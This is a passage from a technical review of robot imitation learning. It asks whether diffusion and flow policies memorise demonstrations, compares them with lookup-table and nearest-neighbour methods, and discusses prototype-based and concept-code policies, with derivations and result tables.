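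The way these policies are usually built and trained gives some reason to suspect that they memorise demonstrations. Engineers typically train them on 50 to 200 demonstrations, yet the networks have over 100 million weights, about as many as image generators trained on billions of pictures. Engineers also continue training until the loss is low on the training data but high on held-out data, which is usually a sign of memorising in machine learning.

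### What the denoising loss rewards

The loss itself points towards memorising. Leave the camera image out for a moment and suppose that the dataset consists of N action chunks a₁, …, a_N. Training adds Gaussian noise of size σ to a randomly picked chunk aᵢ, giving x = aᵢ + σε, and since x and σ are known, estimating the noise is the same task as estimating the chunk. Under squared error, the best estimate of the chunk is the mean of all the chunks that could have produced x, each counted by its probability:

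D*(x, σ) = Σᵢ aᵢ P(i | x).

Every chunk was equally likely to be picked, so by Bayes' rule P(i | x) is proportional to the density of the noise that would turn aᵢ into x. For Gaussian noise that density is proportional to exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖² / 2σ²), and therefore

D*(x, σ) = Σᵢ aᵢ exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

This formula has the same form as the exemplar average, Σₘ aₘ exp(−c·d(s, m)) / Σₘ exp(−c·d(s, m)), except that the distance is squared and 1/(2σ²) replaces the constant c. The weights therefore fall more steeply with distance as the noise shrinks. The exemplar model measures how far a new situation is from the stored situations, whereas the denoiser measures how far a partly denoised action is from the stored actions.

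The three cups from earlier, with stored actions of 0, 2 and 10 cm, illustrate the effect of the changing steepness when the noisy action is 5 cm.

| Noise σ | Weight on 0 cm | Weight on 2 cm | Weight on 10 cm | Estimated action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 3.95 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 3.35 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.9993 | 0.0003 | 2.00 |

The estimate is close to 4 cm at high noise, which is the action of the single prototype, and becomes the nearest stored action at low noise. A policy with a perfect denoiser therefore starts from an average of all its training chunks and ends at one of them as it removes the noise. He and colleagues cite earlier work on image generators, which also found that a model that exactly minimises the loss can only reproduce training images.

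A policy also receives an observation o. Two camera images are practically never identical, so each image in the dataset comes with exactly one chunk. The optimal denoiser can then be written with an extra weight k(o, oᵢ) for each stored image:

D*(x, o, σ) = Σᵢ k(o, oᵢ) aᵢ exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σᵢ k(o, oᵢ) exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖² / 2σ²),

where k is 1 if the two images are the same and 0 otherwise. For a training image this returns the recorded chunk, whatever the noise. For any other image every k is zero and the formula reads 0/0, so the loss places no requirement on the answer. A trained network still outputs something. If it works at all like the formula, its learned features supply the missing weights, and two images count as similar to the extent that they produce similar activations.

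Suppose the network's features give the stored demonstrations the same weights for the new cup at 5 cm as the earlier exemplar policy did with c = 0.5 (0.082, 0.223 and 0.082). The exemplar policy sent the hand to 3.27 cm, the weighted average of the stored actions. A perfect denoiser with these weights sends it to 2 cm in 58 per cent of runs and to 0 and 10 cm in 21 per cent each, depending on the random start, and never to 3.27 cm. Both policies store the same demonstrations and weight them the same way, so the difference comes from how they turn the weighted demonstrations into an action.

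A real network has limited capacity and training, so it may smooth over the gaps between its training chunks. To illustrate this, He and colleagues train a small diffusion model to generate points on a star-shaped line in a plane.

| | 20 training points | 100,000 training points |
|---|---|---|
| About 146 weights | erratic points | a hexagon |
| About 9.5 million weights | the 20 training points again | the star |

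He and colleagues place robot policies in the bottom left corner, with a large network and little data, but the comparison is loose. The large network in that corner has about 240,000 weights for every number in its training set, and the network to its right has about 48. A policy with 100 million weights, trained on 100 demonstrations of 200 time steps with seven numbers each, falls between them at about 700. They also tested an ellipse, a rectangle and a heart, and found that memorisation was "not absolute". The large network filled in the line between training points that happened to lie close together, but returned to the stored points where the gaps were wide.

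### The cup experiment

He et al. trained the standard diffusion policy to grasp a cup with a robot arm, using images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. They recorded demonstrations with the cup at 30 evenly spaced positions, leaving a square in the middle of the workspace empty. They recorded only one demonstration per position so that the data never contained two different actions for the same scene.

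After checking that the policy could grasp the cup at all 30 positions, they tried four kinds of change:

- they put the cup midway between trained positions;
- they moved it slowly from one trained position to another across the empty square;
- they moved it gradually out of the fixed camera's view;
- they left it at a trained position and changed the rest of the scene, by adding a roll of tape or a hammer, altering the lighting, or replacing the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

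A policy that generalised over actions should reach between two demonstrated paths when the cup is between them, and should get gradually worse as the cup leaves the trained area. To measure whether it did, He and colleagues defined a similarity score. Let τʳ be the path that the robot produces, τ¹ the closest path in the training data and τ² the second closest, and let s be the average distance between matched points on two paths. Then

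S = 1 − s(τʳ, τ¹) / s(τ¹, τ²).

If the closest two demonstrated paths are 6 cm apart and the robot stays 0.3 cm from one of them, S = 1 − 0.3/6 = 0.95. If it moves halfway between them, S = 0.5. An exact replay scores 1, even if the robot replays the wrong demonstration and the gripper misses the object.

The policy almost exactly reproduced a training sequence in all four kinds of test. When the cup was between trained positions, the arm followed the demonstration for one of the surrounding positions. With unfamiliar objects in view, the score stayed near 1 for the closest demonstration and near 0 for the next. With strongly altered images, nearly all the close matches were to the same one or two demonstrations, which seem to act as a default. The policy made a recognisable cup-grasping movement even when shown the cat and the dog. The default may arise because very unfamiliar images all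 produce similar activations, which are nearest to those of the same few training frames, but the experiment didn't measure activations.

Some of these tests are weaker evidence for recall than others. In the tests with changed surroundings, the cup is still where it was in training, so the recorded movement is also the correct one. A policy that tracked the cup perfectly and ignored everything else would also score close to 1. In a summary of seven altered scenes, He and colleagues report that the diffusion policy matched the correct demonstration in five and a wrong one in two. Only the two wrong matches are evidence that the policy was not simply tracking the cup.

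The tests with a moved cup are more persuasive, provided the cup has moved far enough. If it has moved only one-twentieth of the way from one trained position to the next, a perfectly aimed reach would also score about 0.95. A cup in the centre of a square of four trained positions is about 0.71 of a side from the nearest demonstration. If paths differ in proportion to the cup positions, a perfectly aimed reach would score only about 0.29 there, so a score near 1 is hard to explain without recall.

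A policy that recalls chunks of demonstrations takes new images after each chunk, and the next chunk can come from a different recording. The complete movement may therefore follow a path that nobody demonstrated, although each piece of it is a copy. He et al. think this is why memorising works so well for robots, because the policy can react to what it sees without inventing an action.

### An explicit lookup table

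If a diffusion policy works as a lookup table, a real lookup table should perform equally well, so He and colleagues built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). An encoder turns each recorded frame (the camera images and, optionally, the gripper's position) into a short list of numbers. The table stores each list with a record of which demonstration and moment it came from. When the robot is running, the encoder does the same for the current frame, ALT finds the stored list with the highest cosine similarity, and the robot carries out the actions that followed the matching frame.

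The encoder learns its similarity without using the recorded actions. It receives two randomly altered copies of each frame, with outputs z and z′, and training lowers

−log [ exp(sim(z, z′)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, zₖ)/τ) ],

where sim is the cosine similarity, τ is a constant (0.4 here) and the sum runs over the other copies in the batch, including z′. The loss is small when the two copies of a frame have similar outputs and copies of different frames do not. The encoder therefore learns to disregard whatever the random alterations change, so the engineer who chooses the alterations also partly decides what counts as similar.

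The researchers compared ALT with the diffusion policy and with a simpler lookup that finds the nearest training image pixel by pixel. All results in this table are for the trained cup positions, and ALT is the image-only version.

| Method | Found the right demonstration | Completed the task | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour on raw pixels | 100% | 63.3% | 0.09 s |
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 100% | 2.65 s |
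| ALT | 100% | 100% | 0.009 s |

ALT also needs much less memory, 45.5 MB against 5.3 GB. Its perfect score shows that the task, as tested, requires only recall. It doesn't show that the diffusion policy works by recall, because a policy with the rule "reach to where the cup is" would also succeed at every trained position.

An explicit table also lets ALT detect unfamiliar scenes. If even the best match falls below a chosen similarity, ALT reports that the scene is out-of-distribution and the robot switches to a safe default behaviour. With a threshold of 0.9, the images-only version raised this warning in all seven altered scenes. With 0.75, it accepted five of them, found the right demonstration each time, and raised the warning in the other two. The stricter threshold therefore rejected scenes that the table could have handled. But a looser threshold may let through a scene where the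 cup is midway between trained positions, because the warning depends on how unfamiliar the image is, and this image looks ordinary even though the recorded movement is wrong for it.

### Finding the right demonstration is not enough

Pixel matching found the right demonstration every time but still failed in more than a third of its runs. Slowness doesn't explain the failures, because pixel matching was about 30 times faster than the diffusion policy. If each method had one run per trained position, pixel matching failed 11 times and the diffusion policy never failed, so chance is also an unlikely explanation.

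A more likely cause is that the images change once the robot is moving. The arm is never exactly where it was in the recording, and the light may have changed too. Raw pixel distance treats these changes alike. If a faint shadow changes 10,000 pixels by 10 grey levels each, it adds 1,000,000 to the squared distance. If the gripper is slightly out of place and changes 100 pixels by 80 levels each, it adds only 640,000. The shadow then has more influence on which frame counts as nearest, although only the gripper matters for the next action. An encoder that has learned to ignore lighting would avoid this error.

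Some failures could have other causes. The first column of the table counts demonstrations, not moments, so a method could find the right recording but start from a frame half a second too late. It could also jump between recordings during a run. He et al. don't break the failures down by cause, so we can't credit the whole gap between 63.3 and 100 per cent to better features.

An earlier experiment isolates the features better. Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, taught a robot to open kitchen cabinets from 71 demonstrations. Their method, VINN, compares the current image's features e with those of the k most similar recorded frames and averages the recorded actions:

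â = Σᵢ exp(−‖e − e⁽ⁱ⁾‖) a⁽ⁱ⁾ / Σᵢ exp(−‖e − e⁽ⁱ⁾‖).

This is the exemplar formula from psychology with c = 1, restricted to the nearest cases. About ten neighbours were enough. To get the features, Pari and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on the cabinet images without the actions. They compared VINN with the same averaging on the original ImageNet features, and with behaviour cloning on VINN's features.

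| Features | How the policy chooses its action | Squared error on held-out demonstrations | Doors opened (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further trained on cabinet images | average of nearest neighbours | 0.092 | 80% |
| ImageNet only | average of nearest neighbours | 0.098 | 0% |
| Further trained on cabinet images | trained network layers | 0.119 | 53.3% |

The first two rows use the same demonstrations and the same readout, so the difference between 80 per cent and zero must come from the features. The held-out error hardly reflects this difference, much as in the earlier driving and Hopper experiments.

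The policies in the first and third rows use the same features but differ in readout. To test both on unfamiliar scenes, Pari and colleagues covered parts of one cabinet and ran each policy ten times per condition. With nothing covered, the cloned policy opened the door nine times and VINN eight. With the signs and the handle covered, the cloned policy opened it once and VINN seven times. With a storage bin covered as well, the cloned policy never opened it and VINN did so five times. With both bins covered, neither policy succeeded. An average of recorded actions always stays within the range of what people did, while trained layers can output almost anything for features absent from training. This may explain VINN's advantage, but ten runs per condition on one door is a small sample.

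### Adding corrections to recall

A pure lookup has no way of returning to a recorded path once the robot has left it, except by finding a recording of someone who did so. Li, Darwiche and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry-Aware Policy Imitation*, add this ability directly. Their method, GPI, treats demonstration i as a curve and computes the distance dᵢ(x) from the current state x to the curve. The action that it derives from this demonstration is

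πᵢ(x) = λ₁ uᵢ − λ₂ ∇dᵢ(x),

where uᵢ is the recorded velocity at the nearest point of the curve, and the second term points back towards the curve. (The gradient covers only the coordinates that the robot controls directly, such as the position of its hand.) The policy then averages over the K nearest demonstrations with weights proportional to exp(−β·dᵢ(x)), which is the exemplar weighting once more, with whole demonstrations as the stored cases.

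Suppose a demonstration moves to the right along a straight line at speed 1, and the robot is 2 cm above the line. The recorded velocity is (1, 0) and the correction is (0, −1). With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the robot moves diagonally, at (1, −1), although the demonstrator never moved downwards. GPI stores individual demonstrations but can produce actions that are not in them, so a test for copied actions alone would miss this kind of memory.

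Li and colleagues compared GPI with a diffusion policy (100 denoising steps) on Push-T, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. "State" means that the policy receives the positions as numbers.

| Policy and input | Average score | Time per decision | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, state | 82.3 | 641 ms | 252 MB |
| GPI, state | 85.8 | 0.6 ms | 0.7 MB |
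| Diffusion, images | 80.9 | 647 ms | 353 MB |
| GPI, images | 83.3 | 3.3 ms | 44 MB |

With ten denoising steps, the diffusion policy took about 65 ms and scored slightly lower. GPI matched or beat the diffusion policy on six of seven further simulated tasks. On the other task, Square, GPI succeeded in 82 per cent of runs and the diffusion policy in 87 per cent.

As with the cabinets, performance depended heavily on the features. GPI scored 88 on Push-T with features from a small network trained only to compress and reconstruct the images, but 41 with an object position estimated from the output of a general-purpose segmentation model. The image results in the table use block positions estimated by a network trained for that purpose. The policy for a real robot that flips boxes uses the output of a network trained to predict the demonstrator's action. Calling these policies "retrieval" is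 accurate for the last step, but much of the learning happens earlier, when a network learns to extract features such as the block's position from the images.

Li and colleagues suggest that diffusion policies succeed because denoising has a similar corrective effect, pulling actions towards the demonstrated ones. If so, a diffusion policy's actions would stay close to its training data partly because denoising corrects errors, and not only because the policy recalls demonstrations.

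### Whether other diffusion policies memorise

He and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments used small datasets, and they expect policies trained on much more data may start to generalise over actions. Their robot evidence comes from a single task. They didn't train a squared-error policy with the same network and 30 demonstrations. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the diffusion method causes the recall or whether any large network would do the same with so little data.

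They also ran an experiment meant to show that diffusion policies have to overfit. They held out a third of the demonstrations and found that the held-out loss was lowest at about training step 650, when the policy's squared error on its own training actions was still around 1,800. A policy stopped there could not have reproduced even the movements it was trained on. But a policy that generalised perfectly would also need to learn its training actions first, so the result shows only that the held-out loss is a poor guide to when training should stop, not that diffusion policies have to overfit.

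Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, found the same weakness in that loss. They studied flow policies, which, like diffusion policies, turn noise into an action over several steps. On Tool-Hang, a simulated task that requires precise insertion, one flow policy succeeded in 6 per cent of runs with one step and 68 per cent with nine, while its held-out error barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.089.

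Pan and colleagues, whose work covers 28 benchmarks, dispute the view that policies act as lookup tables of demonstrations. They gave a nearest-neighbour policy like VINN the state of the Tool-Hang scene as input and varied the length of its action chunks. Its best success rate was 12 per cent, with chunks of 16 actions. Averaged over three network designs, flow policies succeeded 78 per cent of the time and policies trained with squared error 58 per cent. Pan and colleagues conclude that a lookup table can't explain success on tasks like Tool-Hang, though they allow that it might on simpler tasks such as Can, in which a robot arm picks up a can.

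The 12 per cent result is strong evidence against a lookup table that averages the actions of five neighbours, but weaker evidence against recall in general. Replacing the features raised the success rate of Pari's cabinet policy from zero to 80 per cent, so a nearest-neighbour policy that fails with one measure of similarity might succeed with another. Averaging may also reduce success on tasks that need millimetre precision, and a policy that recalls a single chunk doesn't average. Testing whether the flow policy recalls chunks on Tool-Hang would require comparing its outputs with the individual training chunks, as He and colleagues did for the cup.

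Pan and colleagues do report a related measurement, but it answers a different question. They take the training states nearest to a new state, arrange their actions as the columns of a matrix A, and compute

min over c of ‖a − Ac‖,

the distance from the policy's action a to the closest linear combination of the neighbours' actions. Flow policies stayed closer to these combinations than squared-error policies did. A replayed action has a distance of zero, but so does the average of two neighbours, and so does twice the action of one of them. The measure can show that a policy's actions are plausible given the demonstrations nearby, as Pan and colleagues intended. It can't separate recall from interpolation.

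If a policy stored several chunks for similar scenes and picked among them at random, different random starts should produce distinct clusters of actions. Pan and colleagues looked for such clusters in the most ambiguous states of three tasks, for example with the robot exactly on the axis of symmetry of the T in Push-T, where going left and going right are equally good. They found only one cluster each time. Replacing the policy's output with its average over 64 random starts also hardly lowered success, from 97 to 95 per cent on Push-T, from 99 to 97 on a kitchen task and from 80 to 76 on Tool-Hang. These results count against the usual explanation for the success of these policies, that they can choose one of two demonstrated paths where an average would fail. That explanation requires demonstrations that conflict in nearly the same scene, and such conflicts are rare with so few demonstrations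 and so many possible scenes. The results also mean that if these policies do recall chunks, the observation alone determines which one, much as in the derivation with one chunk per image.

In the kitchen task, people had done the subtasks in different orders. Squared-error policies varied the order about as much as flow policies did, apparently by switching abruptly from one course of action to another when the scene changed slightly. With matching network designs, the two types of policy also had similar success rates on most of the benchmarks. If sharp switching between recorded behaviours is a sign of recall, then recall is probably not unique to diffusion policies.

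The evidence for larger policies is indirect. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (2026) argues that because retrieval performs competitively, there is reason to keep the demonstrations in the deployed policy, where an engineer can see which recordings led to an action and change them. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) cites a finding from LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of the LIBERO benchmark, that some policies kept executing memorised action patterns after the objects had changed. This behaviour could come from recall of single demonstrations. It could equally come from a rule that depends on the wrong cue, such as a camera view that identifies the task, since a policy with that rule would also keep acting the same way when an object changes. A score like He's could distinguish the two if the test scenes lay between the training scenes, where a rule would produce intermediate movements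 and recall would not. Looking inside the network for features that respond to a single demonstration could also help distinguish them.

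## Policies that compress demonstrations into prototypes or concept codes

A policy that recalls individual demonstrations has to store them all. Storing summaries takes less memory. For example, 200 demonstrations might be reduced to ten prototypes, or to a few codes that each stand for a stretch of movement, such as reaching or grasping. Researchers who write about prototypes in policies make three different claims. The first is that an engineer built the policy to compare situations with prototypes. The second is that a prototype model, fitted to a finished policy, predicts what the policy does. The third is that ordinary training produced prototype-like clusters inside a network. Each claim can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

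### When averaging hits the obstacle

A prototype is often an average, so it can fail in the same way as a squared-error policy whose demonstrators steer both ways round an obstacle. Suppose a robot collides with a post if it passes within 10 cm of the post's centre. Half the demonstrators pass 15 cm to the left (−15) and half pass 15 cm to the right (+15). If the scene looks the same in both cases, the mean is 0, which is straight at the post. Always aiming at 0 gives a mean squared error of 225, while always going right gives (0² + 30²)/2 = 450, so the policy that crashes has the lower loss. An uneven split doesn't help much. If a share p of the demonstrators go right, the mean is 15(2p − 1), which clears the post on the right only when p is above five sixths.

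Storing one prototype per route solves the problem only if the policy then picks one. Say the left-hand demonstrations started 5 cm left of the centre line and the right-hand ones 5 cm right of it. A policy that blends the two prototypes by similarity, with the exponential formula from before, aims at

a(x) = 15 · tanh(c·x)

when it starts x cm right of the centre line, for x between −5 and 5. With c = 0.5 it hits the post from any start within 1.6 cm of the line, and with c = 2 from any start within 0.4 cm. A steeper similarity narrows the dangerous strip but never removes it. A policy that follows the nearest prototype alone has no such strip.

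Averaging demonstrations within a route is usually harmless and may even help, but averaging across routes causes harm. Three demonstrators who pass at 13, 15 and 17 cm average to 15, and the mean removes some of their wobble. Compression can create conflicts that the data did not contain, so the problem can arise even in benchmarks like those of Pan and colleagues, who found few truly conflicting scenes. If demonstrators went different ways in two slightly different scenes, a network that keeps the scenes apart can fit both, but a policy that merges the scenes into one prototype gives that prototype the mean action.

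### Prototypes built into the policy

Hajimirsadeghi, Nili Ahmadabadi and Nadjar Araabi, in *Conceptual Imitation Learning Based on Perceptual and Functional Characteristics of Action*, encountered this problem in hand gestures. Five people drew six signs in the air for a small humanoid robot, and four of the signs had two forms. For example, some people drew a tick from left to right and others from right to left. Averaging the two forms point by point would largely cancel the sideways movements, so the hand would move almost straight down and up.

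The robot therefore stores several prototypes per sign. Each is a hidden Markov model, which describes a movement as a series of hidden stages (ten here), each with its own typical displacements. When the robot sees a gesture, it finds the stored model that gives the gesture the highest probability and performs the action linked to that model's sign. The teacher rewards it if the sign is right. If the gesture is also at least as probable under the model as the least typical gesture already in it, the robot updates the model. Otherwise it stores the gesture as an exemplar, and once a sign has more than three exemplars it looks for clusters to merge into new prototypes. The distance between two models is

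D(λ₁, λ₂) = (1/T) [log P(x₁ | λ₁) − log P(x₁ | λ₂)],

where x₁ is a movement of length T generated by λ₁, and the robot averages the distances in the two directions. The teacher's reward is what joins two forms that look different under one sign, since nothing in their shapes would.

The robot learned from 210 recordings, with each fifth held out in turn. When it worked from camera data, it formed 10 to 12 such prototypes for the ten forms. It also kept one overall model per sign, trained on all of that sign's forms. Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues compared how well different parts of this memory recognised the held-out gestures.

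| Models consulted | Camera data | Joint-angle data |
|---|---|---|
| One overall model per sign | 67.7% | 85.5% |
| One or more models per form | 89.0% | 96.7% |
| Both | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| Both, plus leftover exemplars | 93.8% | 94.8% |

The overall models recognise a fair share of gestures but are unsuitable for producing them, because the movement they generate may resemble none of the forms. A summary that is good enough for labelling can therefore be unusable for generating actions. Adding the exemplars roughly tripled the number of models to consult and raised or lowered recognition by less than two percentage points. All the test gestures were new recordings of familiar signs, so the experiment provides little evidence about situations outside the training range.

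*Incremental learning of high-level concepts by imitation* (Alibeigi, Nili Ahmadabadi and Nadjar Araabi, 2017), a follow-up, puts all the movements into a single recurrent network and identifies each by four numbers. When several demonstrations cluster, the robot keeps their medoid, the most central member, and drops the others. The medoid of the routes round the post is a route that somebody took, so it avoids the collision. Because the movements share one network, learning a new movement damages the old ones, so the robot has to regenerate its stored movements and train on them again alongside the new one. After training on 20 per cent of a set of handwriting movements with 22 concepts, the robot recognised about 91 per cent of the rest.

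Building a policy out of prototypes doesn't guarantee that it generalises like the prototype formula. Wang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-aware Adaptive Virtual CPU Oversubscription in Microsoft Cloud*, clone decisions about how much computing capacity to promise to customers. Their network turns the recent history into a list of activations h and measures its squared distance to K prototypes, each tied to a real expert trajectory. The policy then computes

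z = −Σₖ bₖ ‖h − pₖ‖²

with learned weights bₖ, and squashes z into a rate between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues point out that z is a quadratic function of h. If the weights sum to zero, the quadratic terms cancel and z becomes a straight-line function. Take a single feature with prototypes at 0 and 10 and weights of −1/20 and 1/20. Then

z = h²/20 − (h − 10)²/20 = h − 5.

The output is −5 at one prototype, 5 at the other and 10 at h = 15, which lies well beyond both prototypes. A similarity-weighted average of the two prototypes' outputs would stay between −5 and 5. So an engineer can truthfully say that this policy decides by comparison with two prototypes, even though it behaves as a linear rule.

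### Codes for stretches of movement

Instead of averaging, a policy can choose from a list of discrete codes. With two codes for the post, "left" and "right", a policy trained to predict the demonstrator's code learns to give each a probability of one half. It then samples one and goes round on that side. This loses some precision, because the code doesn't distinguish between routes on the same side, and another part of the policy has to fill in the details.

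*AutoCGP* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier methods, Behavior Transformer and VQ-BeT, as deriving discrete symbols from the actions themselves, mainly to control noise in the network's continuous outputs. Its own codes are instead meant to represent longer units of skill, called manipulation concepts, which the method finds without human labels.

An encoder reads a whole demonstration, in the form of the robot's own joint and gripper states, and produces a feature vector for each moment t. It then assigns the moment to the nearest of K learned vectors αₖ:

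kₜ = argminₖ ‖Ẽ(t | τ) − αₖ‖,

where τ is the demonstration and Ẽ(t | τ) the feature vector. A run of moments with the same code counts as one sub-task, and the state in which the code changes counts as its goal. Several training losses make the codes useful. From the current state and code, one network has to predict the goal state. Another has to judge whether a state belongs to the sub-task and how far along it is. A third has to reconstruct the robot's state from the code alone, which pushes similar states towards the same code.

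When the robot runs, a transformer picks a code from the current camera image and robot state, and a diffusion policy produces the actions from the image, state and code. Zhou and colleagues report that the method significantly outperformed the comparison policies across a range of tasks and environments, and that stretches with the same code showed consistent patterns of motion.

A code is a concept in the sense used here only if it changes the policy's action, and consistent motion within a code doesn't establish that. The diffusion policy also receives the image and the state, so it could ignore the code. But training favours using the code, because it comes from an encoder that has seen the whole demonstration, including what happened later. The code can therefore indicate that the demonstrator was about to go left when the image doesn't. At run time, the transformer has to choose a code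 without information about what happens later. Since the code is a separate input, an engineer could test its effect directly by holding the image fixed, switching the code and checking whether the action changes in the same way across many scenes.

### Prototype summaries of a finished policy

Other researchers start from a policy that already works and look for prototypes that explain it. *ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) records a game-playing agent trained by trial and error, then uses behaviour cloning to train a second model, called a surrogate, to choose the same actions. The surrogate serves as the explanation.

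ProtoX first trains an encoder f to place two screens close together if they occurred at nearly the same time and the agent took the same action in both. A further layer A may rearrange the results slightly, so that jumping over a pipe can end up near jumping over a hole. ProtoX then compares the current screen x with its prototypes p and adds up the evidence for each action a:

eₐ(x) = Σₚ wₐ,ₚ exp(−β ‖A f(x) − p‖).

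The policy chooses the action with the most evidence. Every 25 passes through the data, training replaces each prototype with the closest recorded screen, so that a person can look at it. Merging duplicates at the end reduced the number of prototypes for one level of Super Mario Bros. from 350 to 17.

Ragodos and colleagues measure fidelity as the share of 10,000 recorded states in which the surrogate chooses the same action as the agent. Agents often hold a button for many frames, and a surrogate could score well by getting only these long runs right, so they also report fidelity at "flip points", states in which the agent's action differs from its previous one. For comparison, they cloned the same agents with an ordinary image network that has no prototypes.

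| Surrogate and test states | Pong | Seaquest | Mario 1-1 | Mario 8-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoX, all states | 95% | 96% | 93% | 95% |
| Ordinary network, all states | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| ProtoX, flip points | 84% | 87% | 94% | 89% |
| Ordinary network, flip points | 80% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

ProtoX reproduces most of the agents' choices with between 12 and 42 prototypes per game, so their behaviour on these states can be summarised briefly. But the ordinary network, which has no prototypes, is at least as faithful everywhere except at Pong's flip points, so high fidelity doesn't show that the agents themselves compare screens with prototypes.

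Higher fidelity wouldn't settle the matter either, because ProtoX learns only from states and actions. Two agents that chose the same actions through different internal processes would produce the same recordings, and therefore the same surrogate. The test states also come from the agent's own play, so the fidelity score, like held-out error in behavioural cloning, doesn't cover unfamiliar states, where the surrogate and the agent may choose different actions.

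One of the paper's examples illustrates the risk. Ragodos and colleagues trained a bad Mario agent that runs into the first enemy without ever jumping. Its surrogate matched the moment of collision to a screen from the start of the game. When they masked parts of that screen, the sky mattered most to the match, and they concluded that the agent looks only at the sky. But the masking tested the surrogate's measure of similarity, not the agent. An agent that ignored the screen and always ran right would have produced much the same recordings.

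Prototype-wrapper networks, or PW-Nets, which Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, introduced, stay closer to the original. They keep the agent's encoder and replace only its last layer. If d is the distance between the agent's activations for the current state and for a prototype, the similarity is

sim = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)],

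where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.01, the similarity is 4.6 at d = 0, 0.68 at d = 1 and 0.10 at d = 3, so only close prototypes count for much. Each component of the action, such as steering left, is a weighted sum of the similarities to its prototypes. People originally picked the prototypes by hand.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, automate the choice of prototypes. They label each recorded state with the largest component of the agent's action. A small network then learns one reference vector per label. One loss pulls each vector towards states with its label and away from other states, and a second preserves which states are neighbours. The recorded state nearest to each vector becomes that label's prototype. They ran the resulting policies in six environments. Four appear here, with the average reward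 for each way of choosing prototypes.

| Prototypes | Car Racing | Bipedal Walker | Pong | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | 219.6 | 312.3 | 12.1 | 214.8 |
| Picked by people or a simple recipe | 220.7 | 308.3 | 10.7 | 216.4 |
| Found automatically | 220.9 | 312.1 | 15.0 | 218.0 |
| Learned together with the task | −10.2 | 197.9 | 8.6 | 131.0 |
| Cluster centres | −1.6 | −105.7 | −19.5 | −423.4 |

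All the wrappers use the same encoder, so the large differences come from the prototypes. Vamshi and Yang attribute the failure of simple statistics to outliers and to actions that are taken in several distinct kinds of situation, much like the two routes round the post. This can't be the whole explanation, because in two further environments the comparison prototypes, which they describe as class means, did about as well as the original agent. On a task in which a simulated humanoid stands up, for instance, they scored 74,980 against the agent's 74,931.

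However, a high reward doesn't show that the wrapper makes the same choices as the original agent. In Pong, the automatic version scored 15.0 and the original agent 12.1, so they must choose different actions in some states. For a PW-Net, we also already know how the original agent turns its last activations into an action, because its last layer is a plain weighted sum with no prototypes. The wrapper can instead show how the agent's encoder arranges situations. If a few real states, used as prototypes, are enough to produce good behaviour, states that call for the same action probably lie near each other in the agent's activations.

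Prototypes may still help people predict what a policy will do. Kenny and colleagues report that PW-Nets led users to better-calibrated trust than standard explanations did. Vamshi and Yang asked 50 people whether a racing car would drive safely in 20 scenes. Half were shown the car's automatic prototypes, and half were told that no explanation was available. In familiar scenes the groups gave similar ratings. In scenes with new road types and red obstacles, where the car failed, the people with prototypes were more likely to expect trouble. Since the other group had no explanation, the study doesn't show whether a different explanation would have done as well.

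### Clusters that nobody asked for

A network trained by plain behaviour cloning might also form prototypes by itself. Researchers have found that late in an image classifier's training, the last-layer activations of all pictures with the same label gather round a common centre, and the centres spread out evenly. They call this neural collapse. In *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, Qi, Yin and Yang (2024) looked for it in the vision encoder outputs of image-based policies.

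They used three measures. For two classes c and c′ with centres μ and variances σ² around them, the first is

CDNV = (σ²_c + σ²_c′) / (2 ‖μ_c − μ_c′‖²),

averaged over all pairs. Two classes with variance 1 and centres 10 apart score 0.01, and with centres 2 apart they score 0.25. The other two measures, STDNorm and STDAngle, test whether the centres are evenly spread. STDNorm is the standard deviation of their distances from the overall mean, divided by the average distance. STDAngle is the standard deviation of the cosines of the angles between them. Complete collapse brings all three to zero.

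In Lunar Lander, where the policy chooses among four actions, all three measures approached zero when Qi and colleagues grouped the images by action. The task of pushing a T-shaped block to a target has no ready-made classes, and they found no collapse when they used automatic clustering to group the recorded actions. They then sorted the images into eight classes by whether the target lay left or right of the block, above or below it, and turned clockwise or anticlockwise from it. With 500 demonstrations, the three measures fell steadily during training, as they also did in a block-stacking task.

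A fall in these measures is weaker evidence for prototypes than it looks. Consider an encoder that outputs three numbers, two for position and one for rotation, spread evenly between −1 and 1. It has no clusters, yet its average CDNV for the eight classes is only 0.17, its STDAngle is 0.47, and its STDNorm is exactly zero because the eight class centres are equally far from their overall mean. A network that started from disorganised activations and learned continuous coordinates would therefore also show a marked fall. Qi and colleagues found that the pattern persisted, slightly weaker, with 64 and 216 classes, which fits continuous coordinates at least as well as eight prototypes. Complete collapse would even be a handicap, because if all images in a class gave identical activations, a decoder with no other input couldn't tell whether a block was 1 cm or 10 cm from the target.

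Clustering doesn't guarantee success, since policies with an older type of decoder clustered similarly but pushed the block badly. Still, Qi and colleagues found that encouraging clustering helped. With only 100 demonstrations the clustering was weak, so they first trained the vision encoder to minimise the three measures and then trained the whole policy as usual. They tested this on blocks in the shapes of four different letters and scored the share of the target that the block ended up covering.

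| Vision encoder | R | O | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.202 | 0.423 | 0.385 | 0.241 |
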